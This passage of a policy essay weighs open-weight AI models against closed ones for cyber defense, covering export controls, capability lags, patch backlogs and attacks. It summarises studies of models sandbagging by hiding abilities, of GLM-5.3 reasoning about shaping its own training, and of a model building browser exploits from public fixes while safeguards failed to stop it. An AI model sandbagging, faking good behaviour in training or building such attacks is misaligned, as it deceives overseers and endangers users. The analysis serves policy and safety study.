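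Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too easy to show a difference, since both models scored close to the maximum. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks. Tests that the best models have nearly mastered will therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

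The usable lead also starts on different dates for different defenders. Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, more than four and a half months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A small hosting company had to wait for Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public in June, withdrew within days and restored around the start of July. That left the company about eight weeks, with a model whose safeguards blocked much of Hugging Face's security work.

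Even a long lead may be too short for defenders to deploy protection. In Commey's baseline case, deployment takes five months on average, and 57% of defenders finish within four months and 77% within seven. If it takes two years on average, only 15% finish within four months and 25% within seven. Cutting the average deployment time from two years to five months would help defenders far more than lengthening the lead from four months to seven.

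These tests also mostly measure the ability to attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. If they are right, defenders with closed models had almost no lead in finding flaws in June, the kind of lead that mattered in the file-transfer example. They still had some protection, because an agent that finds a flaw but can't exploit it does little damage, but that doesn't help anyone repair more flaws.

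It is tempting to draw a line from the six to ten months of 2025 through the four to seven months of 2026 and conclude that the gap will soon close. AISI warns against using its result to predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Each estimate depends on a handful of models, and a single strong closed release can widen the gap again. Forecasts from people inside the industry haven't been reliable either. Anthropic's June forecast gave other companies 6 to 12 months to reach Mythos's class, and Z.ai published the weights of such a model in less than three. (One company isn't many, but one is enough to supply a rogue agent.)

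The gap also depends on what developers choose to publish. If Z.ai had not published GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model at the end of August would have been considerably weaker, even though Chinese developers would have been just as skilled.

### The Commerce Department's order

The US government tried to restrict closed models directly in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

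Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later. CAISI (2026) dates the release of the open weights to June 16, though some accounts date the model's release to June 13. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody writes that the government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. He argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

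That was only partly true at the time. No open-weight model was close to Mythos in June. The nearest substitute was another American hosted model, GPT-5.5, which beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles but was well behind it on the browser flaws. Cody's argument became stronger at the end of August, when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

While the order was in force, it reduced defenders' capability lead. If Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score is a fair proxy for Mythos 5's, defenders using Mythos 5 had been about 36 percentage points ahead of an agent running on GLM-5.2. After they lost access, the best substitute in CAISI's comparison was GPT-5.5, which was only 19 points ahead of GLM-5.2. The agent could keep using GLM-5.2 because nobody could switch off its copy.

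The order may still have improved safety in another way. The government had acted after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic strengthened them before the models came back. A government can pressure a company that controls a hosted model, and the company can change the model for every user at once. But an order aimed at the faulty safeguards might have achieved the same result without taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders using it.

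### Whether open models make restriction pointless

Two weeks after the order, the cybersecurity writer Uren (2026) called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He argued that they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and private systems.

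Uren's main example is a hacker with modest skills who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which studied the hacker's files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let the AI work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks the same hacker could now get similar help from Qwen 3.6, a model small enough to run locally.

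The example is good evidence that ordinary break-ins no longer require a frontier model. An organization that hasn't installed last year's patches is in danger from models that anyone can already download, so restricting new models won't help it. The example is weaker evidence about harder targets. Uren acknowledges that people can't simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, and when he wrote, Mythos Preview was still far ahead at turning flaws into working attacks. A lead at those harder tasks can give organizations time to make the improvements he recommends.

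He also concludes from the case that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing who the user is and what they intend. This is a serious problem for refusal training, because the decision to refuse is based only on the conversation. It is less of a problem for restricted access, because a developer can learn something about users by checking their identities and their authority to test a system. So the case may be a better argument for vetting users of hosted models than for abandoning restrictions.

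### What export controls can reach

Khawam agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. To enforce an export control, officials need a company or shipment they can stop. They have one before publication, when the weights are on the developer's servers, but afterward there may be thousands of copies, and a rule against exporting them would mainly restrict people who comply voluntarily.

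Chips are another possible chokepoint because they are physical goods made by few companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. The controls may also give Chinese developers another reason to release model weights. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Chinese startups short of chips struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time. If a startup publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. GLM-5.3's improvement through post-training alone also suggests that a developer can quickly improve a model's hacking ability between its largest training runs.

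Governments could also regulate the companies that host open-weight models. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, mentions efforts in Washington to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts would then have a reason to check their customers, which could make it harder for a rogue agent to rent a model. But liability wouldn't affect an agent running on stolen hardware, because it has no host. It would also burden defenders without GPUs, such as a small hosting company that pays somebody else to run GLM-5.2.

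### China's unsettled choice

The US government can't decide what Chinese developers publish, but Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from releasing weights. He infers that Chinese officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as settled policy. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better protection against loss of control. He concludes that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them.

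He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change the Chinese government's mind, because people in China can hardly communicate online without being identified, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. If he is right, a successful attack on a Chinese bank or power company by an agent running on a Chinese model could slow open release more than anything the United States has tried.

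Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing its model weights was an early sign that Chinese developers also see a risk. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified delaying weights publicly on safety grounds. The delay matters as a precedent, but it gave defenders very little time to prepare. At Commey's baseline rate, only about 9% of them would finish deploying protection in two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public.

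On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI tools that discover software flaws. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the proposal could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion weights or with certain world-leading capabilities.

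Size is a poor way to identify the models that matter most for security. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the limit, but the model that CAISI rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had evaluated, GLM-5.3, is well under it. The provisions on capabilities and flaw discovery might still cover a successor to GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 itself would be exempt because the controls exclude technology that is already public.

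The proposal also exempts access through websites, apps and other hosted services, so if Beijing used it to stop new releases, China would be withholding its models only in the narrower sense. Foreign defenders could still use a new Chinese model on Chinese servers, but they couldn't run it privately on confidential logs, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

There is little sign yet that Beijing intends to go that far. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as a reminder that China can cut off the supply of open models. Reuters had reported in July that officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.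 Companies that rely on downloaded Chinese models could keep the versions they have but might not get better ones. Policy analysts discuss this dependence as a question of "AI sovereignty", a term in the full title of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security.

### Whether the United States could ban open weights

American officials have considered several measures against Chinese open-weight models without settling on one. Some suggested export controls in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported in September. A measure designed to punish alleged theft of intellectual property may do nothing about rogue agents.

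In early November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban could be implemented depends on what it forbids. The United States could most easily stop American companies from publishing strong models, since it knows who they are. But the strongest open-weight models aren't American, so this would barely change what a rogue agent can download. Just Security, a national security law forum, argues that such a ban probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would push users around the world toward Chinese models.

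A ban on using Chinese models would bind a hospital in Ohio but not an agent running on a server in another country, where the weights would still be available. A ban on sharing copies would be hard to enforce, as past attempts to restrict encryption suggest, and might be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

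Some writers propose a middle course. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but wants developers of both open and closed models to be required to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Both proposals would be more useful if developers could build safeguards that survive retraining. Until they can, the surest way to make an open-weight model safer is to make it less capable of attacks, but a rogue agent could then use a stronger Chinese model instead.

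A restriction would preserve the lead only if at least the United States and China stopped publishing stronger weights at about the same time. The two governments have set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but neither is an agreement about weights. If the leading developers stopped publishing, developers in other countries that were behind would also gain from publishing their own weights.

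Even with complete cooperation, nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A joint halt to new open-weight releases would keep rogue agents that rely on downloaded models near the level closed models had reached in the spring of 2026, apart from gains from fine-tuning and better software. Hosted models would continue to improve, so their lead would grow every month instead of staying at four to seven months. The case for a joint halt is therefore stronger than the case for restriction by a single government, but defenders who host their own models would be limited to the same old weights as the agents.

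## Whether wider access produces more defense

Neither a capability lead nor a freely downloadable model protects anyone until defenders use it to repair something. Supporters of open release expect more repairs if more people have strong models. But in open-source software, people who already had strong models in 2026 were finding flaws far faster than anyone could check and fix them.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

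Protecting a machine from a flaw means finding the flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a fix, testing it and installing it. A model can speed up all of these steps, but different people do them, and finding flaws faster only adds to the backlog of the people who confirm them.

By early November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but roughly 28,000 of the possible flaws its models had found were still waiting to be reviewed or reported. Anthropic uses six security firms to review findings and still says human review limits the pace. Those firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported only 1,862. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of them. If another thousand people searched the same projects with the same model, most of what they found would join this backlog.

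Weaker tools make the queue worse by adding more false alarms. In an experiment accompanying CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, AI agents searched 60 projects for new flaws. According to the technology company noze's article *GLM-5.3*, the agents produced 759 crashes, and manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. The firms that reviewed Anthropic's findings confirmed 94% of them. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a raw crash is much cruder than a written finding, but the difference is large enough to matter. A stronger model may help maintainers most by reducing false alarms. If so, a few people with a very good model could produce more repairs than many people with a mediocre one.

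Sending maintainers a fix along with the report also helps. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs from the security firm's initiative across 70 open-source codebases, of which 1,357 are confirmed. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466, and another 213 proposed fixes await a decision. About 23% of all reports have led to an accepted fix, nearly twice Anthropic's share, probably because reviewing a fix takes a volunteer less time than writing one.

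Neither count includes whether users installed the patches, and many may never do so. Companies that own their code can write and install patches themselves, and Anthropic's business customers patched flaws much faster than volunteers did. Wider access should therefore help most where the person with the model can also change the software.

### What an attacker can skip

An attacker doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and has to succeed only once.

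| Task | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Search the code | Search the code, or study a published fix |
| Check it | Convince a maintainer that it is real and serious | Try it, since a failed attempt often costs little |
| Build something | Write a fix that breaks nothing else | Write an attack that works |
| Deliver it | Get every user to install the fix | Reach one user who hasn't |

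Attackers can use a published security fix to build an attack before the fix reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on this "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built a working attack against each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12 hours.

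Mozilla had been using a good model, Mythos Preview, since at least May, and GLM-5.3 was no better. Mozilla's users were exposed because a fix became public before it reached them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, which is still slow compared with 12 hours.

The experiment also shows how an attack can fail. The researchers spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome without success. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. They reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27. When an attack depends on two flaws, defenders can stop it by repairing either one, so well-protected software gives them a better chance than the table suggests. (This was also a case of outsiders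 using an open-weight model to get a flaw fixed, though they reached the model through hosting services.)

### When better models for both sides help defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a technology. They found that for attacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later. The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely across military examples, and that missiles probably favor the attacker.

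The file-transfer program with ten unknown flaws shows why the advantage can shift from one side to the other. Suppose the defender and a rogue agent have equal models, and each independently finds any given flaw with probability p. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the agent can use a given flaw with probability p(1 − p). This probability is highest at p = 1/2. It is low when p is near 0, because the agent finds few flaws, and when p is near 1, because the defender misses few.

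Now suppose that a flaw the defender finds has only a probability r of being fixed on a particular machine before the agent arrives. The agent can then use a flaw with probability

p × (1 − r × p).

The table shows how many of the ten flaws the agent can use on average.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All fixes arrive in time (r = 100%) | Most do (r = 80%) | Fewer than half do (r = 40%) |
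|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

If r is 80%, equal improvement starts to help the defender once both sides find more than 62.5% of flaws, but even perfect models would leave the agent two flaws out of ten. If r is 50% or less, equal improvement always helps the agent. So Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that equal improvement eventually helps the defender depends on fixes reaching machines.

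If identical models find exactly the same flaws, the probability falls to p(1 − r). This leaves the agent worse off, but it still gains from each shared improvement unless every fix arrives in time. Defenders do best with new code that a company repairs before release, where r is close to 100% and giving everyone a better model helps defense.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against assuming that publishing AI research favors defense the way disclosing a software flaw often does. Disclosing a flaw helps defense because it tells people about one problem that they can repair. A published model is even less like a flaw report than published research is, since it helps people find problems that nobody has listed yet, and each needs its own repair.

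Whether wider access produces more defense probably depends on the software. A model release could make browsers harder to attack while making old, neglected programs much easier to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) rejects the idea of a single overall balance, because the term can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how strongly each side is tempted to strike first.

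### What defenders have found with open models

Z.ai has published the largest count of software flaws by an open-weight developer. On August 14, its disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. Z.ai had made only 53 of them public, and the ledger doesn't give the number fixed, so it isn't evidence that finding the flaws protected anyone.

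The ledger is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3 or about open release. Axios reports that Z.ai credits the findings to its GLM models in general. According to noze, the security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, and two university laboratories and another security company submitted most of the rest. Noze concludes that the total measures a coordinated program rather than a model. Z.ai published the ledger two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights, so none of the findings can have come from people who downloaded that model. Some may have come from people who downloaded earlier versions, but the program looks at least as much like Project Glasswing, in which chosen partners search important code, as like open release.

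*We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, reports a more controlled test. It compared models on one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets users open a record without checking that they have permission. The score combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model finds. Given only a prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 32%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found.

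This is encouraging for defenders with small budgets, but 39% is a low score. A tool would get that score if it found 39% of the real flaws and 39% of its reports were correct, and someone would have to sort the false reports from the real ones. Semgrep's own product scored between 53% and 61%. Semgrep has an interest in that comparison, but adding specialized software improved the score by more than the difference between the two models. Semgrep also audited the benchmark in *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) to check whether GLM-5.2 had been lucky. When it tested GLM-5.3 in August, it found that the model was good value but still slightly behind the best models (Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*).

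Z.ai's own results suggest that GLM-5.3 added more to attack than to defense. They appear on the company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

A defender already using GLM-5.2 gained about seven percentage points on the first test, while an attacker got more than three times as many successful attacks on the second. Both tests are imperfect, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, and defenders also build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious. Still, the largest improvement was in the ability that attackers need most and that open-weight models had lacked.

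On the first test, GLM-5.3 has already caught up with the closed models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that when a field nears a performance ceiling, neither attackers nor defenders can count on having a better model, so the outcome depends on which side the ability inherently favors. If finding flaws is approaching that ceiling, defenders will have to rely on repairing them faster.

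### What attackers have done with open tools

Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, reported in August 2026 that someone had used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents reportedly mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed who was responsible.

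Calling the attack "fully autonomous" appears to be an exaggeration, since Taiwan's government said the attackers combined manual work with AI agents (Al-Monitor, 2026). The attack is also weaker evidence against open weights than the phrase "open-source agents" suggests. The open-source parts that Dream identified, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent platforms, software that passes instructions and results between a model and its tools. Such software can work with a hosted or a downloaded model. Keeping weights private wouldn't have kept these platforms from the attackers.

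There is more direct evidence that attackers choose models from developers that publish their weights. Bloomberg reported on August 24, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers said the hackers mostly used DeepSeek because it was cheap and seldom refused requests, even though it was less capable than other models. Some groups had also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT.

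This supports Saxe's prediction that attackers would accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid restrictions. But DeepSeek also offers hosted access, and it's unclear from the summary whether the hackers ran the weights themselves. If they used DeepSeek's own servers, the company could have stopped them without keeping any weights private. The doubling could reflect more hackers or more ambitious orders as well as better tools.

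These were state-sponsored groups, which could probably have found or built a substitute for any single withheld model. Commey's calculations suggest that the people to worry about are less skilled attackers who would act only if attacking were easy. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but this is a competitor's assessment of ability, and as of early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Epoch AI's experiment makes a long delay before such an attack seem less likely, because it imitated an unsophisticated attacker and cost about as much as a good laptop once the test environment was ready.

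### What researchers can do only with the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside the model, retrain it, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat their experiments.

AISI's transparency researchers showed the value of such access in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it can. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify them. Questioning the models wasn't enough, because they convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining their internal workings looked more promising but wasn't reliable. Briefly training the models on correct answers was the most effective way to recover the hidden abilities. A developer could let selected researchers do this without publishing the weights.

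Some important research doesn't require access to a model's weights. While reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions might affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). For example, it considered that a bad action might become more likely if training reinforced it. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards.

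Højmark and Newman found this by reading what the model wrote, which they could also have done with a hosted model if its developer had shown them its full reasoning. Finding out where the behavior came from is harder. Højmark and Newman suspect that it came from the model's attempts to work out how its trainers would score it. To check, researchers would need to follow the model through its training, and a published model shows only the result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Højmark and Newman therefore want outside evaluators to study models while developers are still training them, which a developer could allow even for a model it never intends to release.

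It is hard to know how far findings about open models apply to withheld ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability by Epoch AI's measure, a longer lag than CAISI's four months. A worrying behavior found in GLM-5.3 is worth looking for in stronger models, especially those with similar training. The absence of a behavior in GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence about stronger models, because they might be able to do what GLM-5.3 can't.

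Even models from the same company can behave quite differently, as Mythos 5 and two newer models did in Anthropic's simulation of one of its own security incidents. A researcher who had studied only one of them would have been badly wrong about the others. Open weights are good for discovering problems and developing tests, but someone still has to run those tests on the withheld models, and outside researchers can't do that unless the developer gives them access.

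### What small hosting providers can add

A small hosting company does most of its defensive work by installing updates for customers who may never think about them and by switching off machines that intruders are using. It rarely writes the software it runs, so if it used a strong model to find a new flaw in a popular program, it would have to report the flaw to the same overworked maintainers as everyone else.

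A web hosting company could get more from a model by using it to install fixes sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company runs 400 customers' websites and takes ten days to install an important update because it has to check that nothing breaks. If a model does much of the checking and cuts the wait to two days, each such update saves 3,200 days of exposure across the 400 sites. The company wouldn't need the best hacking model available for this, but the model's work would have to be accurate, because a bad update could take hundreds of sites offline.

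Price is becoming less of an obstacle. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model scores three points below the best closed model on a general index and costs 60% as much. Mozilla judges that either kind can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. But it bases that judgment on the length of task that a model completes half the time, so an employee would still have to check the result before applying it to customers' sites.

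Running the strongest open-weight models privately is harder. Z.ai's download page lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion weights, not the 320 billion in the news report quoted earlier, so it needs much more hardware than that report implied. Noze mentions software called colibri that can run GLM-5.2, which is the same size, with about 25 gigabytes of memory. It does this by reading most of the model from disk as needed, which works on an ordinary server but is slow. A hosting company might use it to check settings overnight, but probably not to track an intruder during a live attack.

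Finding a few more flaws may not protect such a company much. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, starts from the observation that attackers already have more flaws available than they have the capacity to exploit. If AI agents give them that capacity, a company gains little by fixing one flaw and leaving nine others. It would do better to limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

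Whether wider access produces more defense depends partly on speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder who has to get past several defenses before anyone notices, and finds that the relative speed of attack and detection matters most when there are few defenses, as at many small companies. Defenders can also slow an intruder down by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave, or locking accounts after suspicious behavior. A hosting company can do all three without an AI model, though a model could help it decide which alerts deserve attention.
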